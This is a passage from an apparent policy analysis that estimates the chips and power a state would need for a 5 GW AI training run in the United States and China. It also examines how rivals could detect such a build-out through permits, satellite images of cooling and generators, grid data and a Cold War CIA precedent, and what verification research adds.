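High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. The Hindustan Times reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing an advanced type, but that only about a fifth of the output is usable. Epoch estimates that Chinese memory will support only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. Huawei's other chips depend on slower memory, old stockpiles of foreign parts and smuggling. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

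Spare electricity should become more useful to China as memory becomes less scarce. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte grows from almost threefold to ninefold. Huawei could then make many more chips, but they would still be slow, and running them would take gigawatts. Faster chips may not cut that need much. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei told customers in September 2026 that its next training chip would arrive three quarters early, and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. The chip is made with the same SMIC process as the 950, so most of its extra speed probably comes from extra silicon, which uses more power.

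### The 5 GW case in each country

The United States had roughly 36 GW of AI capacity in late 2026, if it kept its 72 percent share of a world total of about 50 GW. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts expected American data centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 GW, apparently counting data centres of every kind. A 5 GW run would use about a seventh of the 36 GW. The first limits on a run across existing sites would be the links between them and the software, as in the invented state, and also the president's legal authority to take over the chips. The earlier estimate of 5.5 to 8 months applies.

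Power would be the limiting factor for a new single site in the United States. American buyers get about 72 percent of the world's AI chips, so by the formula in the previous section, the chips would arrive by month 17. The buildings would be ready around month 18, and on-site power in month 30 on the central estimate. The government could shorten the wait by taking over a commercial site already under construction. Meta's Hyperion site, due in early 2028, would hold almost exactly the number of chips the run needs.

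China's starting point is much lower. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in autumn 2026 that Chinese companies had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented abroad, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian site ServerNews. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 6 million, with a similar number rented. The two estimates leave 3.6 to 4.8 million in China, which draw about 5 to 10 GW at 1.3 to 2 kW each.

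On paper, that is just enough for the run. But many of the chips sit in small clusters, and Huawei, Nvidia and other designs would have to work together. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for frontier training. It finds that a third of the chips in those clusters, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, are in rented clusters, which leaves about 2.4 million in China. If the government could link all of these, they would finish the run in about 160 days instead of 100, but every other large AI project in the country would have to stop in the meantime.

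A new Chinese site would run out of chips long before it ran out of power. The run needs 4.3 years of Huawei's 2026 output. If Huawei made 1 percent as much as Nvidia, and Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, Huawei would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and 1.4 million in 2028. The state would then have just over half of the chips it needed by the end of 2028. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a centre with 100,000 home-grown AI processors opened in Zhengzhou in the summer of 2026. Even if each processor matched an H100, the run would need 38 such centres.

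China's chip limit is partly its government's choice. The United States has allowed applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China since January 2026, but the Chinese government has effectively blocked imports to help domestic chipmakers. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so a government intent on breakout could probably increase its chip stock faster by letting H200s in than by building anything.

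### How far to trust the comparison

Several prominent people expect electricity to give China an advantage. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that companies would soon make more chips than they could turn on, "except for China". OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap". Both want American power stations built faster for their own data centres, so they have reason to stress the danger. Xie argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so whoever has the cheapest electricity will win. That may be true of selling AI services, but in a breakout a state cares much more about how soon it can finish the run than about what the power costs.

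Qian takes the opposite view in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, arguing that cheap power helps China run inefficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks. She adds that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, so the national total is a poor measure of how much AI could use. Industry's share matters less, however, because China's government can order factories to close. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead in energy and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

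Estimates of China's computing vary much more than estimates of its electricity. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, credited China with 39 percent of world AI computing and the United States with 31 percent. Epoch's estimate is 10 percent for China and 72 percent for the United States. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports official Chinese data that put China's total at 788×10¹⁸ FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. If that were 39 percent of the world's AI computing, the world would have had the equivalent of only about 2 million H100s, but chipmakers had already sold several times that many. The institute's figure is therefore either old or missing most American chips.

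ChinaTalk counted 2.7 million H100-equivalents in China and checked the count by estimating how many the country's AI users would need, which gave 2.8 million. The close match is only limited support for the count, because the second figure depends on a guess that 20 percent of chips are working at any moment. At 10 percent it would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million.

Even with errors of this size, chips would still be the limit for China at a new site. At the top of Epoch's range, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 6 percent of Nvidia's, and the run would need almost three years of Huawei's production at that rate. How far the shortage holds China back is less certain, because computing is only part of what makes a model good. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for training as China, but that Chinese models are only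 about six and a half months behind, partly because Chinese developers train on the outputs of stronger models.

The result for the United States is less certain. Power is the tighter limit on a new site only if generators take much longer than buildings, a point Patel and Ostrovsky dispute. If a government order brought the generators in 18 months, the low estimate, they would arrive at about the time the buildings were finished.

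## What a rival can see of a power build-out

Most of the equipment that powers a data centre stands outdoors. Generators, transformers, power lines and cooling units are large, and in many countries a developer must apply for permission to install them. A rival can follow a build-out through public documents, satellite images and grid measurements, each of which helps at a different stage.

### The signs in the order they appear

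| Sign | Usual lead before energisation | Where a rival can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase and permit filings | 2 to 4 years | Local government databases, news reports |
| Connection request | 2 to 4.5 years, or longer if the site needs a long new line | Reports by utilities and grid operators |
| Orders for transformers and turbines | 1.5 to 5 years | Manufacturers' accounts, trade press |
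| Earthworks | 1 to 3.6 years | Free satellite images |
| Substation and short lines | 6 to 24 months | Sharper satellite images |
| Generators | 3 to 12 months | Sharper satellite images, air permits |
| Cooling equipment | 3 to 9 months | The sharpest commercial images |
| Heat | None, since the site is already running | Thermal images |

The leads are estimates for a gigawatt-scale site. Those for substations, generators and cooling equipment are judgements, and the rest are based on the waiting times in earlier sections and on construction records.

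American developers file public documents before they start building. A data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air permit, and Epoch AI uses the applications to find the number and size of the generators, the number of buildings, the owner and the address. Requests to connect to the grid are less useful, because queues like the one in Texas are full of projects that nobody will build. An equipment order is better evidence because the buyer has committed money, but manufacturers usually report totals without naming customers.

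Earthworks are the first sign of a build-out that a rival can see without relying on documents. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the land every few days at 10 metres per pixel, which is sharp enough to show cleared ground, new roads and roofs, and anyone can download the images. An analyst needs about 50 centimetres per pixel to tell generators from cooling units, and 30 or better to count the fans on a cooling unit. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, which a government could afford.

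Data centres in Epoch's data take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from first construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows one project, a 100 MW data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. Khazna said on 15 October that it had broken ground, and an image from 14 October confirms it.

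Khazna's later statements were less reliable. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was not close to complete until August. Khazna may have meant something else by the announcement. It had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026. On that schedule, the earthworks were visible about 26 months before opening, the steel frame 16 months and the roof 13 months.

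A developer can avoid some of these signs, such as cleared land, by moving into an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis. The electrical work there was still visible. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image marking where a 150 MW substation would go, and by May 2025 that substation was supplying the site.

Once a data centre is running, ordinary images show little except parked cars and any further building work. Nearly all the electricity it uses leaves as heat, so Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site has started running. A rival can't easily fly drones over another country's data centres, and satellite thermal images are much less detailed.

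### How images become megawatts

The best outside measure of a data centre's power is its cooling equipment, which has to remove nearly all the heat that the chips produce. The chillers of a large site are hard to hide, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out. Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The analyst identifies the type, measures one unit, counts the rest and calculates:

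critical IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = critical IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead covers heat from power supplies and lights, so total cooling capacity lies between critical IT power and facility power.

Epoch's worked example is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From the image, the model estimates that the building has 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the permit implies almost the same capacity, 211.7 MW. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch assumes for Google, the building's critical IT power must lie between 175 and 210 MW, and its facility power between 210 and 250 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts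 the whole site at 237 MW of critical IT power and projects 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028.

Each Omaha tower removes about 30 MW of heat. The 4 GW that the state adds in the 5 GW case would need about 105 to 135 of these towers, too many to be mistaken for a warehouse's air conditioning.

Most estimates are less accurate than the one for Omaha. Product specifications suggest that real capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where Epoch could compare the model with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that value. This comparison probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch had adjusted it using some of the same reference values after larger early errors. Epoch also estimates that 80 percent of its figures for critical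 IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. A site that drew 5 GW could therefore appear to draw between 3.6 and 7 GW, and one time in five the estimate would be further off.

Counting more buildings on the same campus would not make the estimate much more accurate, because an error in the model's figure for one type of chiller is repeated for every building that uses it. Errors should partly cancel only across sites with different equipment, so a national total is likely to be more accurate than the figure for any one site.

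The largest mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which remove far more heat for their size. It calculated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one such building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects this design to become rarer as chips use more power.

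Generators provide a second estimate. An analyst can identify gas turbines by their round exhaust stacks, multiply their number by the model's rated output, and allow for spares. The 35 turbines photographed from the air at Memphis averaged 12 MW each. At that size, the 4.8 to 6.8 GW of generators in the 5 GW case would mean 400 to 570 machines. Backup diesel generators used to be a good guide to a site's full load, but the largest AI sites increasingly have too few to replace their grid supply.

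The third estimate comes from the grid connection. At Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists compared a substation of unknown capacity with one that the utility had said was 150 MW. They were about the same size, so the first probably also supplied about 150 MW. The utility's figures later supported this. For larger sites, an analyst can count the power lines and judge their voltage from the towers. A substation's capacity limits what the site can take from the grid, but the site may take less, because the substation may have spare transformers or serve other customers.

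Combining these estimates narrows the range. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch had six sources, including substations, cooling units, turbines and direct reports of the site's power. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

### What the two public counts cover

Epoch's database and the International Energy Agency's satellite programme are the main public attempts to do this worldwide. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), published in November, projects that the 93 AI sites mentioned earlier will grow from 17 GW to about 50 GW when complete. Satellites and other records therefore already point to about 33 GW still to come.

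*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) describes the 17 GW as "inferred potential capacity" as of September 2026. This is the load the sites could support, and they could actually be consuming much less. The world's AI capacity is also growing more slowly than the capacity of these sites, which rose tenfold in two years. Many of the 93 sites are on the list because companies are building them now, so most started from almost nothing. In an earlier report, the IEA found that the capacity of such sites had more than tripled in 18 months, which is slower than tenfold in 24.

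Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The sites in the database have a total facility power of 19.6 GW. If the missing capacity uses the same power per unit of computing, the world total would be about 43 GW, with a range of 25 to 65 GW. This range is consistent with the earlier estimate of more than 50 GW, but it is so wide that many other totals would fit too.

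Both counts miss much of the world's AI capacity, largely because small sites are harder to find. Epoch notes that data centres under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing. These gaps matter less to a rival worried about one very large new site. Forty sites of 100 MW could escape notice for years, but a single 4 GW site would be easier to spot because it would need several high-voltage lines and more than a hundred large cooling units in one place.

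Because the industry discloses so little, the IEA uses data on worldwide shipments of AI servers as well as images, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. The shipment data help estimate the global total, but they do not show where the servers went.

### Traces in grid data

Electricity markets publish prices and demand by region, often hour by hour, and some companies sell records of voltage and outages. In June 2026 a group at Stony Brook University in New York tested whether the release of an AI model leaves a trace in these data. Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares areas near the developer's data centres with similar areas elsewhere:

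effect = (after − before, near the data centres) − (after − before, in the comparison areas)

The second bracket removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere, such as a rise in the price of gas. The method works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The researchers chose comparison areas whose earlier trends matched and repeated the analysis with random dates and places. They also adjusted for weather, fuel prices and industrial demand. Because companies released the models at different times, the researchers could compare areas at different stages.

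One study found 0.5 to 1 extra power outages a year near AI data centres. In the worst-affected zone of the PJM grid, wholesale electricity prices rose by up to 25 percent while the AI models were being trained or used. Nearby fossil-fuel plants generated hundreds of extra gigawatt-hours, about as much as 45,000 households use in a year.

That last figure looks too large to come from the models alone. At 150 MW for 120 days, the Grok 3 run would have used about 430 gigawatt-hours, and the study includes much smaller models, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2. The estimate probably includes general growth at the same data centres.

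The larger difficulty for a rival is that the study starts from information about where and when models were trained, which is what a rival would be trying to find out. Developers rarely disclose this, so the study relied mostly on public release dates and had verified training information for only four models. A rival would have to work backwards from a disturbance on the grid to an unannounced run. It would have no release date to help, because a state attempting a breakout would not publish one until the run was over, if at all.

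On-site power removes much of the trace that a build-out leaves on the grid, and the effect on power quality reversed near data centres with their own generation. A new 4 GW load connected to the grid would be easier to notice, because on a grid the size of Texas's it would add 4 or 5 percent to the record demand. The grid operator would know at once, and an outsider might see it in the regional figures if the government kept publishing them.

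A rival might also be able to detect the rhythm of a training run without any published data. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a sensor plugged into an ordinary socket can record it. Suppose the power draw of a 5 GW site on the Texas grid swung by 2.5 GW as its chips paused and resumed together. By the formula in the section on on-site generation, the frequency would begin to change at about 0.36 hertz per second, which is easy to detect. But such a site would probably need batteries, which would hide most of the swing.

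### How the CIA measured a Soviet enrichment plant

American analysts faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they tried to estimate how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union could make. Soviet plants then used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through long chains of porous barriers and uses a great deal of electricity. For a given technology, a plant's output is proportional to the power it uses, so the CIA tried to find out how many megawatts each site received.

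Henry Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how his colleagues in the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division estimated the electricity used by Soviet atomic sites in the Urals. Economists estimated how much electricity the region generated and subtracted what its towns and ordinary factories would use. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled the Boston area's power supply, traced the lines and power stations that fed each site. Senior officials doubted that either method would work. Soviet censors checked everything published about electricity in the Urals, the authorities restricted travel, and the only serious studies of the whole network were two German military reports from 1944.

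In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from *Ogonyok*, a popular Soviet magazine, of the control room in Sverdlovsk that managed the Urals grid. On the wall behind the operators was a diagram of power stations, substations and lines. Someone had taped over the names and meters, and the edges of the diagram were missing. Neither man knew what the symbols meant or which way was north.

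Reeves began with the one station he could recognise, the Kama hydroelectric plant, which matched a long panel in the corner. The plant had 24 small generators, and he had seen its line connections in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications also mentioned two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could identify the next panel, and he used other reports to identify more. He guessed that certain dots stood for generators. British engineers had visited two stations in 1957 and counted five generators at one and eight at the other, and the matching panels had five and eight dots.

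Reeves used a published distance to find the enrichment plant's power supply. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of the first 220-kilovolt line from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, where the enrichment plant was, well short of Sverdlovsk. Photographs from reconnaissance balloons helped him trace other lines by the paths builders had cut through the forest, and the width of a path indicated how many lines it held. By his own count, he used 103 Soviet articles, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

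In April 1959, eight months after he showed Lowenhaupt the picture, Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. That was about half what the American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used. He put the Kyshtym plutonium reactor at 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent, and an unidentified atomic site near Nizhnyaya Tura at up to 100 MW.

A U-2 spy plane photographed the enrichment plant that July. Analysts concluded from the pictures that Reeves's estimate was about 10 percent too high, which puts the true figure near 900 MW. Their figure was a better outside estimate, not one from Soviet records, but the comparison suggests that his margin of error was realistic. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the flight provided no check on his figure for the reactor.

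In a second article, *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls that photo-interpreters needed months of steady work with expert consultants to understand pictures of an enrichment plant, partly because Soviet engineers had designed their own plants instead of copying American ones. He had expected good pictures to show a plant's power use, cooling water and new construction at a glance. Epoch's misreading of Fairwater shows that unfamiliar equipment still causes errors.

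By 1961 the analysts could also see expansion in progress. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, which drew on early satellite photographs as well as U-2 flights, estimated that the region had about 6,500 MW available and another 3,500 to 4,000 MW planned or under construction. The enrichment plant used about a seventh of the available power, so it was hard to hide.

### What the power estimates missed

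Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 American intelligence had located every Soviet centre for producing bomb material and had reasonably accurate figures for the power that the diffusion plants used. Its estimates of how much enriched uranium those plants made were still very uncertain, because output depended on the plants' efficiency, which nobody could see from outside.

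The Soviet Union had also begun to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. It started a pilot plant in 1957 at Novouralsk, the same site whose power Reeves was measuring. A much larger centrifuge plant began working there by 1962 and was complete in 1964. That year, American intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. Centrifuges need only a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion needs for the same enrichment, so power measurements that had worked well for diffusion plants could reveal little about centrifuge production.

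The Soviet Union tried to keep its interest in centrifuges secret. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuges, went home and patented a design in the West. Soviet officials regarded this as theft but decided not to object, because a protest would have revealed their interest.

The same weakness applies to AI. An analyst who knew that a site drew 5 GW for 100 days would still have to guess the chips and number format. The estimates for the H100 and Rubin in the 5 GW case run from 1.8×10²⁸ to 10.6×10²⁸ FLOP on 8-bit numbers, almost a sixfold range. Better training methods would add to the uncertainty and leave no trace outside the building. But no known substitute for AI chips would save power on the scale that centrifuges did, and each new generation of chips becomes public when its maker starts selling it.

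### Open and closed societies

| Sign | Open society | Closed society |
|---|---|---|
| Planned land use, generators and connections | Permits, utility statements, queue figures | Few filings; official plans, press reports and spies |
| Equipment orders | Company accounts and trade press | Mostly visible if the state buys abroad |
| Earthworks, lines, generators, cooling | Satellite images, with documents to check them | The same images, with less to check them against |
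| Regional demand and prices | Published, often hourly | Published selectively |
| Heat | Thermal images | Thermal images |

Countries differ most in what a rival can see before construction starts. Epoch regards permits as one of the most reliable sources on future plans, but many countries do not publish them. Without permits, an analyst may not know whether three finished buildings are the whole project or the first tenth of it. Published plans can also differ from what a company builds, even in the United States, as xAI's unpermitted turbines at Memphis showed.

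Filings also help people find sites. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for following construction at a known site than for finding new ones. When Epoch learned that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county for cleared land and compared the buildings there with those at an Amazon site in Indiana. An intelligence agency can search whole countries this way, but it will find sites later if it doesn't know where to look first.

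The lack of filings can also distort comparisons between countries. TRT Haber reports that the IEA found about 180 GW of planned gas plants linked to data centres in the United States, compared with 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW in the rest of the world. Much of the gap must be real, since American gas is cheap and the United States has the most AI data centres, but some of it may exist because so many American plans are public.

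Satellite images show closed countries about as well as open ones, but images of closed countries are harder to interpret. Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings, so analysts have to look for the cables coming out. Epoch still estimated the power of Huawei's campus at Horinger and the dates of its first earthworks and first working building.

The Soviet Union went much further to hide its nuclear plants. It built ten closed cities that appeared on no map, put some facilities inside a mountain and banned flights overhead. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific leader, worried that steam from cooling towers would reveal its first plutonium plant. At his request, the government moved the site to a lake, where the water could cool the plant without towers.

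A modern state could copy Kurchatov by cooling a data centre with water from a lake, a river or the sea, and would then need few of the outdoor cooling units that Epoch counts. At 4 GW, though, it would have to warm about 95 cubic metres of water per second by 10 degrees, more than the Thames normally carries into London. A rival could look for the warm water with a thermal satellite, and could still follow the power lines to the site. Putting the data centre underground would hide the building but would not reduce the heat it has to get rid of.

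Secrecy may fail for ordinary reasons too. Most of Reeves's evidence came from Soviet newspapers and technical journals. Censors removed what they recognised as secret, but editors had reasons to celebrate new power lines. A closed state today has to hide a build-out from satellites that pass every few days and keep its own engineers from publicising it out of pride, while an open state has to hide it from local residents, reporters and county clerks.

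## How much warning power construction gives a rival

A rival that sees a cleared field still has to work out what the site is for while construction continues. Its useful warning is therefore shorter than the time from the first earthworks to the start of operation.

warning time = build time left when the first sign appears − time needed to confirm it

The build time ends when the capacity is switched on. The state then still has to finish its training run, which gives a rival that wants to stop the model about 100 more days to act.

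*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warning signs that are both early and reliable. These aims conflict because every month spent checking a sign shortens the warning. Reeves, a CIA engineer, took eight months to estimate the power of the Urals enrichment plant, starting from a magazine photograph. An analyst with fresh satellite images and a database of known sites might need three months. The estimates below use both durations.

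### Three routes to 5 GW

If the state takes over five of its existing sites, the power is already on, so a rival gets no warning from power construction, however good its satellites are. The rival might still notice the effects on customers, because the state would have to take about 3.1 GW from chatbots, cloud services and social media, and their users would complain within days. But by then the run would be weeks from starting, and the rival would have four or five months until the run finished.

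On the earlier estimates, on-site generation would be ready 18, 30 or 60 months after the decision. Suppose the new halls take 18 months to build and the state starts them as late as it can while still finishing them when the power is ready. On the central estimate of 30 months, it would break ground in month 12, and the earthworks would appear in satellite images with 18 months of building left. Confirmation would take three to eight of those months, leaving a rival 10 to 15 months of warning.

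If the state has to wait 60 months for large turbines, satellite images still give a rival 18 months of warning, because the state doesn't break ground until month 42. The extra two and a half years of waiting come before construction starts, so they add to the warning only if the rival learns of the turbine order.

A grid connection can give more warning because more of the work happens outdoors. On the low estimate of 24 months, substation work starts in month 3, and a rival gets 13 to 18 months of warning. On the high estimate of 78 months, the state spends 18 months on studies and then five years on new lines. If it files a public application for the route at the start of those five years, the rival gets 52 to 57 months of warning. If the rival has only images, and permits and land take up half of the five years, it gets 22 to 27 months.

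| Route and estimate | Power ready | Warning from images alone | Warning if the rival also learns of orders and filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sites | Already on | None | None |
| On-site, low | Month 18 | 10 to 15 months | 10 to 15 months |
| On-site, central | Month 30 | 10 to 15 months | 22 to 27 months |
| On-site, high | Month 60 | 10 to 15 months | 52 to 57 months |
| Grid, low | Month 24 | 13 to 18 months | 13 to 18 months |
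| Grid, high | Month 78 | 22 to 27 months | 52 to 57 months |

The last column assumes that the state orders its generators on the day it decides. In the low cases, the state takes over equipment that other buyers have already ordered, so a rival has no new order to notice.

Warning times range from zero to nearly five years for training runs of the same size. A state in a hurry would choose a route from the top half of the table, so a rival should not plan on the longest warnings. The state could also add only 1.1 GW of generators at its largest site and train for eight and a half months. If the generators took 12 months to build, the rival would have four to nine months of warning, and the construction would look like an ordinary commercial expansion.

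Power construction gives a rival warning only of the part of a run that exceeds the state's existing capacity. In the 5 GW case, a rival can be confident that no run above 10 GW will start without new construction. This useful reassurance weakens as the state's data centres grow. If their power grows 1.9-fold a year, as the world total recently has, the limit rises from 10 GW to 19 GW after one year.

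### What a power figure leaves out

A gigawatt of chips serving chatbots has much the same buildings, cooling and substation as a gigawatt of chips training a model. Hourly demand might help tell them apart, because people use chatbots less at night and a training run continues around the clock. But companies can fill the quiet hours with research, and batteries can smooth out the dips in demand when a run pauses.

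A data centre's power capacity is also a poor guide to the chips inside it. The 5 GW estimates varied almost sixfold depending on the chip and its power overheads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a data centre is harder to assess if it mixes older, less efficient chips with newer ones, or AI chips with ordinary processors. Most large fleets are probably mixed in these ways.

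An analyst cannot tell from power alone whether several sites are working on one model. Five 1 GW sites draw the same power whether they serve five companies or share a single training run. The data passing between the sites would show whether they are working together, but the fibre that carries it may have been in place for years, so there may be no new construction to observe.

Any fixed alarm level goes out of date as algorithms improve. On the trend described earlier, a rival with a 5 GW alarm would have to lower it to about 0.6 GW within two years to detect a model of the same ability. Jason Ross Arnold therefore argues in AI Frontiers that analysts should track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, as well as chips and data centres. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which DeepSeek developed with much less infrastructure than American rivals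 had used. Senior US officials said it surprised them.

This matters more for an agreement that bans a particular capability than for a breakout, because a breakout depends on a lead over rivals. If everyone has the better algorithms, a 0.6 GW run gives nobody a decisive advantage. The danger is an algorithmic improvement that only one state has, which rivals could not detect from its power supply.

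### False alarms

Most signs of a large power build-out have innocent explanations. Developers will never build many of the data centres for which they have requested grid connections in Texas, so a rival that treated each request as a real project would wrongly expect dozens of breakouts. The rival could rule out most of these speculative projects by waiting for earthworks, but it would lose a year or more of warning.

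*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that aluminium smelters and desalination plants have power needs comparable to those of AI data centres, and that their transmission lines are visible in public satellite images. An analyst should be able to tell a finished data centre from a smelter by its cooling equipment, but can't yet do so when looking at a half-built substation.

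Commercial growth is the hardest case for a rival to distinguish from a breakout, because the site really is an AI data centre. Companies already plan 5 GW campuses, and the largest commercial training runs may need that much power between late 2028 and 2030. Arnold imagines American analysts correctly counting China's stockpile of advanced chips but wrongly concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service.

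Suppose one of the 93 large AI sites tracked by the IEA were a breakout site, and an analyst's test flagged 90 percent of breakout sites and 10 percent of ordinary ones. The test would probably flag the real breakout site, but it would also flag about nine ordinary ones.

chance that a flagged site is the breakout = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 92 × 0.1) ≈ 9 percent

These error rates are invented, but even a good test produces mostly false alarms, because breakouts are rare and commercial data centres are common.

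### Missed cases

Monitoring power construction detects changes in supply, so it misses existing capacity that is put to a new use. Redirected data centres are the clearest case. A rival may have had accurate figures for all five sites for years and still get no warning from power construction when they are redirected.

A rival could also miss data centres built inside existing industrial areas. A data centre that takes over a closed factory's connection needs few new lines, and regional demand may only return to its old level. Developers do this for ordinary commercial reasons, since a working connection saves years. Few industrial sites would have enough capacity for 4 GW, though, so this gap matters more for a run spread over many places.

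Monitoring can also miss computing spread across several sites that are each too small to attract attention. Wasil and colleagues list this as a limit of methods that need no access to the country being monitored, and they expect coarse energy measurements to catch only large violations.

### What verification research would pair with power data

Researchers have studied these limits mostly with treaties in mind. Wasil and colleagues describe monitoring energy either by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices that measure activity on the grid. An analyst could then convert the energy into an approximate number of FLOP. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite economic researchers who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. They say the conversion to FLOP needs more research, and the sixfold range in the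 5 GW case supports that caution.

Proposals for AI agreements rarely depend on power monitoring alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds satellite surveillance in six and power monitoring in five. It divides the work of enforcing an agreement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping new chips from going elsewhere, and finding undeclared chips. It concludes that finding undeclared chips is the first of these tasks to become impractical as the computing needed for a violation falls.

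Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A 5 GW training run uses 500 times as much power. If each year algorithms cut the required FLOP to a third and chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt, the power needed to train an equally capable model would fall from 5 GW to 10 MW in a little over four years. Both trends could slow, but a treaty that relied on satellites would probably need other evidence well before then.

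For a breakout today, undeclared chips are a smaller worry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Of the rest, China held 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners held 3.36 million. If these counts are in H100-equivalents, as Epoch's matching total suggests, even all 3.36 million would fall short of the 3.8 million that the 5 GW run needs. However, Epoch had located only 15 percent of the chips in the data Koopmanschap and Barten used.

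According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), satellite and infrared images would probably work best alongside inspections of suspect sites. The paper also suggests using documents from data centre suppliers, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Inspectors could then compare a building with its design to look for undeclared rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

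Wasil and colleagues add customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Customs data could show a country importing many more chips than its known data centres need. They cite an American programme that pays whistleblowers who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. They doubt that rewards would be enough in a secretive project, and suggest regular interviews with employees.

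Combining sources helps only if their errors are different. In the example with 93 sites, a site flagged by one test has a 9 percent chance of being the breakout. If a second independent test of the same quality also flagged it, the chance would rise to 47 percent, and a third would raise it to 89 percent. Satellite images and grid data are a weak pair because they both measure power. If both show 4 GW, the rival knows the site's size more accurately but still doesn't know what it is for. A report from an engineer at the site would add much more.

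Redirection would escape several of these methods. It needs no new chips and little new money, so it would leave no trace in customs records and little in financial records. An inspector can immediately recognise a data centre from inside, but Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to identify a forbidden run. Employees and displaced customers are therefore the most likely source of warning.

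*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes, however, that electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments can share them more easily. Without exposing a spy, a state could show its allies the power lines to persuade them that a build-out was real.

### Whether rivals could see a bid coming

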